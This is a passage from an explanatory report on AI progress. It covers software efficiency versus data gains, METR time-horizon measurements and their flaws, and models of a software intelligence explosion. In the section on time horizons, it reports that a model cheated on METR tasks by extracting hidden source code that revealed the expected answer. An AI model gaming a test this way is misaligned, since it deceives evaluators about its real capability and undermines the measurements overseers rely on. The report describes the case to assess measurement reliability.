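The reconstructed total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. This is weak confirmation because the 22,000 is so uncertain. If Whitfill's ninefold correction to the rate applied in full, that gain would shrink to about threefold. The full correction is probably too large, since the MIT team directly measured a bigger gain than that even in tiny models. But a partial correction could still remove much of the gain the team set out to explain.

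Other studies differ on which gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that find larger savings from mixture-of-experts models, which grow with scale. One finds a sevenfold saving at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. If either paper is right, the rate relative to ordinary Transformers is above zero, but even more of the progress depends on compute.

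Some software gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers. The standard one needed 1.4 times as much compute as the fastest new ones in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much in models with 1.2 billion. Tests on small models alone would have overstated the gain for larger ones.

### The case for better data

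A rival explanation is that most of the progress came from better training text. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He noted that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of AI-generated text about mathematics, programming and other subjects that benchmarks test. Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and Millidge put the revenue of two firms that supply such data at about $1 billion each. He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and suggested testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute.

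Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models using the combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Over the period, newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

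Multiplying those two gains gives 44-fold. But the 2025 recipe and text together improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the MIT ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the largest change in the MIT reconstruction happened before their first year. The MIT team trained every model on the same web text and measured how well it predicted more of that text. This test can't detect gains from better text or from learning to answer benchmark questions. Better data could therefore explain much of the rise in benchmark scores, while a few design changes explain most of the fall in loss.

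The cheap GPT-2 replica, nanochat, may be an example of both. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nanochat's roughly 100-fold software gain might consist of eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering that uses the chips more fully. These numbers are guesses, and other splits would also fit the total.

One reply to the data explanation is that careful selection of text may matter less in large models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on versions of it cleaned by five standard filters. Most of the filters seemed to help the smallest model, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version, given enough passes through the text.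 Large models even benefited from extra documents with randomly shuffled words.

Filtering is still useful today. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a developer would need about 10³⁰ operations before 240 trillion tokens of raw web text beat a standard filtered version. The largest current training runs use roughly a thousandth of that or less. Their result doesn't cover text written by experts or other models, which is much of what Millidge had in mind.

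Epoch AI's newsletter gives weight to both explanations, better data and scale-dependent methods, but finds neither sufficient. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on the output of larger ones and still found very fast progress. But capabilities also improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

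Patel and Han also warn against concluding from their figures that work on model design hardly mattered. They argue that it mainly made larger training runs possible, since training tends to become unstable and memory runs out as models grow. Small experiments barely show the benefit of such work. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory that researchers published in 2019. It brought little benefit at first, because they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but several large models later adopted it.

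### If compute grows more slowly

In an extreme case, better methods would be worthless without more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a simple formula:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the methods, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 does not increase capability if *T* stays at 100. Raising *T* to 1,000 as well increases capability to 1,000,000. On this formula, even brilliant researchers would soon stop making progress if their compute were fixed.

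The same paper gives a reason to doubt that they would be. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. If they had expected a fixed amount, they would have looked for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from the past record how well that search would go, because the leading companies have had little reason to try it.

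Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around Hanson's first mechanism, in which compute lets researchers try more ideas. They assume that progress in methods depends on the compute available for experiments and that ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, methods settle into a matching rate of growth:

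growth rate of methods = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are about equal, software improves as fast as compute grows, which would explain Hanson's coincidence. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028, they expect AI to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

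The forecast assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption is open to dispute and that, if true, it rules out runaway progress through software alone. Tom Davidson, who studies that possibility, objects that researchers can learn from small experiments, and that progress in algorithms has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than outside researchers have.

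Forethought argues that scale-dependence could change the forecast in either direction. If much of the past progress came from growing compute, progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, and a limit on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer. But each increase in compute may also make new methods worthwhile, so developers who stop scaling at a much higher level of compute might find many improvements that don't help at today's scale. New methods would also be hard to suppress while compute keeps growing, because the best ones become easier to notice. For example, at 2026 scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM.

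Ho and colleagues could not test whether the savings from better software depend on scale, because they had too few suitable models trained with different amounts of compute. This is even harder to judge for post-training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, probably works better at large scale because it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. But Forethought knows of no study that measures how its savings change with compute.

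## The length of task that AI systems can complete

Savings in compute only show how efficiently developers can reach a result that someone has already reached. Tadepalli separates this efficiency from capability, the share of AI research tasks that an AI system can do at all. If a new method lets a company run a model for a tenth of the cost, the company can run ten copies and get ten times as much done, but only on tasks the model could already do. Similarly, Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The argument for sudden advances is about new capabilities, so it depends on capability itself growing exponentially on some scale.

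The main attempt to build such a scale comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It rates each system by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length, called the time horizon, has grown exponentially since 2019. The New York Times has compared METR's graph of this growth to Moore's law (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

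### How METR builds the scale

METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In one of the longer tasks, which Understanding AI describes, a programmer takes about eight hours to speed up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics processors.

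To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR has no usable timings for 29 per cent of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to:

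chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A larger β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so its estimated chance of success is 80 per cent on a 70-minute task and 30 per cent on a 48-hour task.

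According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. The model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks near its own horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

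### The trend up to spring 2026

METR's first study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 of the models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times, with 95 per cent intervals where it has them:

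| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The new figure for 2019 to 2025 still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

After METR revised its tests, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was a fifth shorter. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. The old and new trends also cover slightly different sets of models. A forecast that depends on the exact doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR included.

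Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, lists these values for recent models, with 95 per cent intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
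| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

METR's latest fit to this data gives a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, almost the same as in January.

### Running out of long tasks

The series stops in spring 2026 because the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the latest models. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30, so METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has published no horizon for several later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

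Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a model's horizon. METR has made 34 of the tasks public. When it left these out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because they included a group of five machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

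Cheating has made the measurements even less certain. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from the model's other test scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

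### From a working day to a working month

METR treats a month of work as 167 hours. The number of doublings from a horizon of eight hours is:

log₂(167 ÷ 8) = 4.4

At 131 days per doubling, this takes about 19 months, or 15 to 23 months across the interval around that rate. At 196 days per doubling it takes about 28 months, and at the 89-day rate since 2024 it takes 13 months.

The leading models passed eight-hour tasks around the start of 2026, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 at the faster rate or spring 2028 at the slower one. METR's first study extended the trend since 2019 and put the date in 2030. Ho and colleagues converted their combined benchmark score into a time horizon and forecast that it would reach 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

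All these dates assume that the trend continues beyond the longest tasks anyone has tested, and they don't show how valuable a 167-hour horizon would be.

### Is human time the right scale?

Time has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one task takes twice as long as another, but the longer task may not be twice as hard for an AI. Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 could do tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, which one could describe as 5,400 times "harder". Lewis would object that such test results can show which model is better but not how many times better.

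Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to test its assumption that difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. They replaced the assumption with a flexible curve that all 26 models share, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's approach did. The curve rises almost in a straight line over most of the range but is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's graph.

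This is a smaller problem for the forecast than it may seem. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their own scores for each model's underlying ability, once rescaled, follow METR's graph almost exactly. A forecast of when AI can do month-long programming tasks is also about task length itself, so it requires only that the growth stay regular, not that each step be equally hard. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than METR's. If difficulty again rose little with length above 30 hours, a small improvement in ability would greatly increase the horizon, while a steep rise in difficulty would hold it back for years.

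The human times are also very noisy. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which would make the best models look better than they are. A rough correction lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven and a half, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

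Another bias works in the opposite direction. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could give up on tasks, that METR mostly cut them off after eight hours, and that it averaged only the successful times. Counting the failures would increase the estimated task lengths, and so the models' horizons.

If METR had measured every task as half its true length, all the horizons would be half as long as they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that changes with the length of the task can distort the trend. This may have happened among the longest tasks, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the first study, acknowledges in a note for METR (2026) that such an error could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

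The fitted curve is flawed in that failures on short tasks can raise a model's estimated success rate on long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and these failures make the curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled.

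### What a 50 per cent success rate is worth

A model that succeeds half the time is very useful if the user can easily check the result, because the user can run it again after a failure. But retries help less than they would if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even unlimited retries would not have raised its success rate there much above two-thirds.

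If checking takes a lot of work, the 80 per cent horizon is a better guide. For the 2025 and 2026 models in the table, it is four to ten times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, and it ranks the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50 per cent horizon but a shorter 80 per cent horizon. This fits the more cautious wording of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which said in February that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour.

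METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at similar rates, so requiring more reliability delays the date at which AI reaches a given task length by a fixed amount. If the 50 per cent horizon stays five times as long as the 80 per cent one, a month-long horizon at 80 per cent arrives 2.3 doublings after one at 50 per cent, or about ten months later at the faster growth rate. Kwa says some work needs a success rate of 98 per cent or more. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches 98 per cent only on tasks of about a minute, but that figure is unreliable because METR has far too few tasks to measure success rates that high. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon reliably would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

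### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Their instructions are complete, a program can mark them, and they don't require knowing a project's history or consulting a colleague. In the first study, models did much worse on "messier" tasks. METR's *Notes* describe another test, in which recent AI agents solved a standard set of real software problems. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

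The horizon also varies widely between fields. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision is poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. If the horizons in two fields both double every 131 days, a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings, or about two and a half years, behind. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which supports treating the gaps as delays.

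In some fields the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to video understanding, where the time humans took on a task predicted AI success poorly, and a later study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa adds that OpenAI saw no link between pay and the model's success rate in tests of freelance programming jobs, although pay ought to reflect the hours involved.

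The meaning of very long horizons is unclear even for software. Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, but none of METR's tasks do. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a programmer who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might need no manager. Kwa writes that there is "no right answer", because no task in METR's set would distinguish these two cases. The argument for sudden advances depends on knowing where the target capability falls on the scale, which is possible for a month-long, self-contained programming task but not for "doing a programmer's job".

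### Exponential, faster or levelling off

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and found that its turning point had already passed, in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of that spring, had a horizon of about two hours, so a curve with its turning point there would level off near four hours. The 95 per cent intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both lie entirely above four hours. These results rule out an S-curve with such a low ceiling but not one with a higher ceiling, because the early part of every S-curve looks exponential. METR's reply raises the same problem as an objection to the method, since small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings.

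*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A METR researcher replied in a comment on the post that the data go back to 2019 and that the other curves would probably not fit the earlier years well.

Many people expect growth in task length to become faster than exponential. Todd gives the usual reason in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* An AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks lasting several weeks should also manage tasks lasting several months, so later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. Kwa accepts a version of this argument, since an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 also fit this prediction, but a few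 years of exponential growth at a new, faster rate would look much the same.

The shape of the growth curve matters much more for distant targets than for near ones. The table starts from a task length of eight hours, and the first doubling takes 131 days.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 167 hours (a month) | Time to 2,000 hours (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 16 months | 24 months |
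| The same time | 19 months | 34 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 22 months | 49 months |

In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after about three and a half years. Forecasts of automated AI research that use the horizon are very sensitive to this choice. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the number that sets how quickly doublings get easier or harder can move the forecast arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

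### How much of the growth comes from software

The horizon rises with better software and with more compute, so by itself it can't show that software is improving exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues separated the two by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same methods throughout. Within a family, ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. In terms of yearly growth rates (the natural logarithm of the factor by which each quantity grows in a year):

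growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

They knew how fast the horizon and compute had grown, so they could solve for software. It came to 1.27, a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency each year. A horizon that doubles every 196 days has a growth rate of 1.29, so the terms in brackets add up to:

1.29 ÷ 0.454 = 2.84

Software's share is 1.27 ÷ 2.84, or 45 per cent. With the rounded doubling time of seven months it is 48 per cent, so about 46 per cent is a fair central figure. But the interval on the software estimate is wide, and the share could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. The comparison also covers only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated some of the horizons from other benchmarks.

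This split greatly weakens the case for a sudden advance from software alone. If compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would double about every 14 months instead of every six and a half. Going from eight hours to a month of work would take over five years. It may take even longer, because in their model software progress slows when compute growth does.

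In the forecast, the slowdown in OpenAI's projected compute delays a month-long horizon by four years at a 50 per cent success rate and by seven years at 80 per cent. More demanding targets are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. There are also weak signs in the data that extra compute lengthens the horizon less in larger models. If so, even a week-long horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

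## AI systems that speed up AI research

The trends in software efficiency come mostly from years when people did the research. If AI systems do it instead, better software also means more researchers, so progress could speed up as software improves. This makes a stronger case for sudden advances than steady exponential growth does, because the doubling time would shrink.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

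Let *A* be software efficiency and *R* the total research done so far, and suppose that efficiency grows as a power of that total:

*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency (*A*) doubles when cumulative research (*R*) doubles once. To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.

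Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
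|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 21 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 years | 23 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

When *r* is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software while physical compute and human staff stay fixed. No real process reaches infinity, and *From AGI to ASI* notes that frictions usually slow such growth long before that point and bend it into an S-curve. Nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

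The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, although some of them will duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* allows for this with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*E* is current research effort, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, *r*, are λ ÷ β. Duplication leaves the threshold at *r* = 1 but makes the doubling time change more slowly. With *r* = 2, each doubling is 16 per cent shorter than the last if λ = 0.5, compared with 29 per cent if there is no duplication (λ = 1).

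An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a sudden advance. Suppose efficiency doubles once a year while people do the research, and then AI systems take over and work ten times as fast. The next doubling takes 1.2 months. If *r* is 0.83, each later doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, but efficiency still grows a thousandfold in about two years. The size of the initial speed-up can therefore matter as much as *r*.

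### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort every two years, *r* is 2. Both rates are hard to measure, and effort is perhaps the harder of the two.

Chess has the best data. The developers of the chess program Stockfish estimate how many rating points each new version gains, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

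Epoch AI also made estimates for image recognition, satisfiability solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning, measuring research effort by the number of authors who published in each field. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was significantly above it. Each estimate uses a single average growth rate, so nobody can check whether the equation fits. Epoch AI trusts the chess result more than these four.

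Tadepalli lists later estimates, including those of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and of Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, all from 2025:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
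| AI models, mainly the compute needed to run them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Economists have estimated a value of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

The value of *r* depends on how much improvement each increase in research effort produces, so it can be high even when progress is slow. Linear programming algorithms improved only ninefold between 2001 and 2020, but their *r* can still exceed 1 if research effort grew less than ninefold over the same period.

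The estimate of *r* can fall above or below 1 depending on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a yearly rate of 0.92 (as a natural logarithm) and staff at leading AI companies at 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23 per cent a year, a rate of 0.21, and using that figure would raise *r* to 4.4. Counting the compute spent on experiments as part of research effort raises the growth rate of effort to 1.15 and lowers *r* to 0.8.

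The loop also requires gains in run-time efficiency, because the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on how efficiently each one runs. But the figures for image recognition measure efficiency in training, and those for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a program needs. Savings in training can still help, for example by reducing the computation that experiments need, but they don't directly double the number of researchers.

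### The case for an explosion

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for an explosion in a report for Forethought. They start from an AI system that can do every task in AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments and training the next system. They argue that soon after such a system exists, its developer could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would speed up sharply, and the returns to research would determine whether it kept accelerating.

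For language models, they used a doubling time of six months for both training and run-time efficiency, the midpoint between estimates of eight months for training and four months for run-time. They compared such rates with the growth of research effort and estimated that *r* is between 1 and 4.

They also argue that efficiency is only part of software progress. ChatGPT was much more useful than the GPT-3.5 model behind it, but nobody can say how many doublings of efficiency that improvement equals. If improvements of this kind make AI a better researcher, an *r* calculated from efficiency alone is too low.

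*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that research could speed up abruptly even if *r* does not exceed 1. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast because of better software and more chips. If AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows tenfold a year while theirs stays the same, total research grows by 9 per cent in the first year, 82 per cent in the second and 450 per cent in the third, although AI's growth rate never changes. This calculation assumes that AI research simply adds to human research. If people remain essential for some steps, those steps will limit the total.

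### Experiments need compute

The number of AI systems doing research can grow on a fixed stock of chips, but the experiments they want to run need chips too. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a laboratory where labour and compute matter equally, increasing labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed raises research output 30-fold if σ is 2, about twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

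Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute. An elasticity that high would let large numbers of AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead measured compute in terms of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra compute.

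The dispute is therefore largely the one between Davidson and Josephson, over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method trains a model of a given ability with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This argument holds if what researchers learn from an experiment depends on the model's ability, but not if it depends on the number of operations, because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments of, say, 10²⁴ operations each.

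The estimate of *r* that counts compute as research effort gives compute a weight of about two-thirds and labour one-third. If compute is fixed and experiments get no cheaper, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effective effort by only 26 per cent (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 3, and this estimate puts it at 0.8. If experiments get cheaper as fast as AI researchers do, the threshold returns to 1.

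Training time is another obstacle. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, it can't help with research until those three months are over. A developer can use a more efficient method to shorten the run, but that leaves less of the gain for making the model better. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress, but thinks workarounds could still allow an explosion.

### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

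Tadepalli rejects the simple formula's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks that must all be done, some by AI and the rest by people. Software progress can raise either capability, which is AI's share of the tasks, or efficiency, which is the amount of work a given stock of chips does on them.

Suppose that only efficiency improves. AI work becomes almost free, but everything waits for the tasks that people still do. With unlimited AI work, the most research a laboratory can do is:

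ceiling = human staff × (1 ÷ human-only share)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. If tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), automating 90 per cent of them raises the ceiling tenfold. Brooks's argument puts the same limit on programming tools. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating 90 per cent raises the ceiling about 370-fold, while automating half raises it only sixfold.

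If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the chips still supply the same total amount of work. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 would have the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, even if AI learned to do every task. Meanwhile, ideas would keep getting harder to find.

An explosion therefore needs the returns to be above 1 for both. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the two growth rates already given:

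efficiency returns = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The number of long tasks in METR's test set falls off in such a way that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The calculation is:

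capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

In the numerator, 1.31 measures how quickly long tasks become rare, 0.46 is software's share of the horizon's growth, and 1.93 is the horizon's yearly growth rate since 2023. In the denominator, 0.39 is 1 − σ and 0.86 is again the growth of staff. So when cumulative research doubles, the ceiling on research rises about 11-fold.

The capability returns look well above 1, but the estimate depends on very little data. Tadepalli estimated the 1.31 from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks over one hour gives 0.52, which lowers the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has almost the same effect, and making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their lengths may not resemble those of real research tasks. Two other sets of tasks gave 1.34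 and 1.87, but one covers ordinary office work and other occupations, and the other fixes to open-source software.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. In 37 per cent only the capability return was, in 7 per cent only the efficiency return was, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither was. The 49 per cent is the share of input combinations that accelerate when the ranges are chosen to cover the published estimates, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

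The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, because efficiency had the lower returns of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress affects the outcome more than any other input. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

The 0.92 depends heavily on one low estimate, 0.09 a year for gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. Leaving it out would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, and using it alone would lower them to 0.1. It arguably deserves more weight, because an explosion by definition happens with compute held fixed, when gains from larger training runs would stop. But it measures training efficiency, and the model requires a figure for run-time efficiency.

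The model leaves out two things that could change the answer in opposite directions. It omits the compute used for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the feedback loop. It also assumes that AI never automates all research, and it counts better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as an efficiency gain.

### What laboratories observed in 2026

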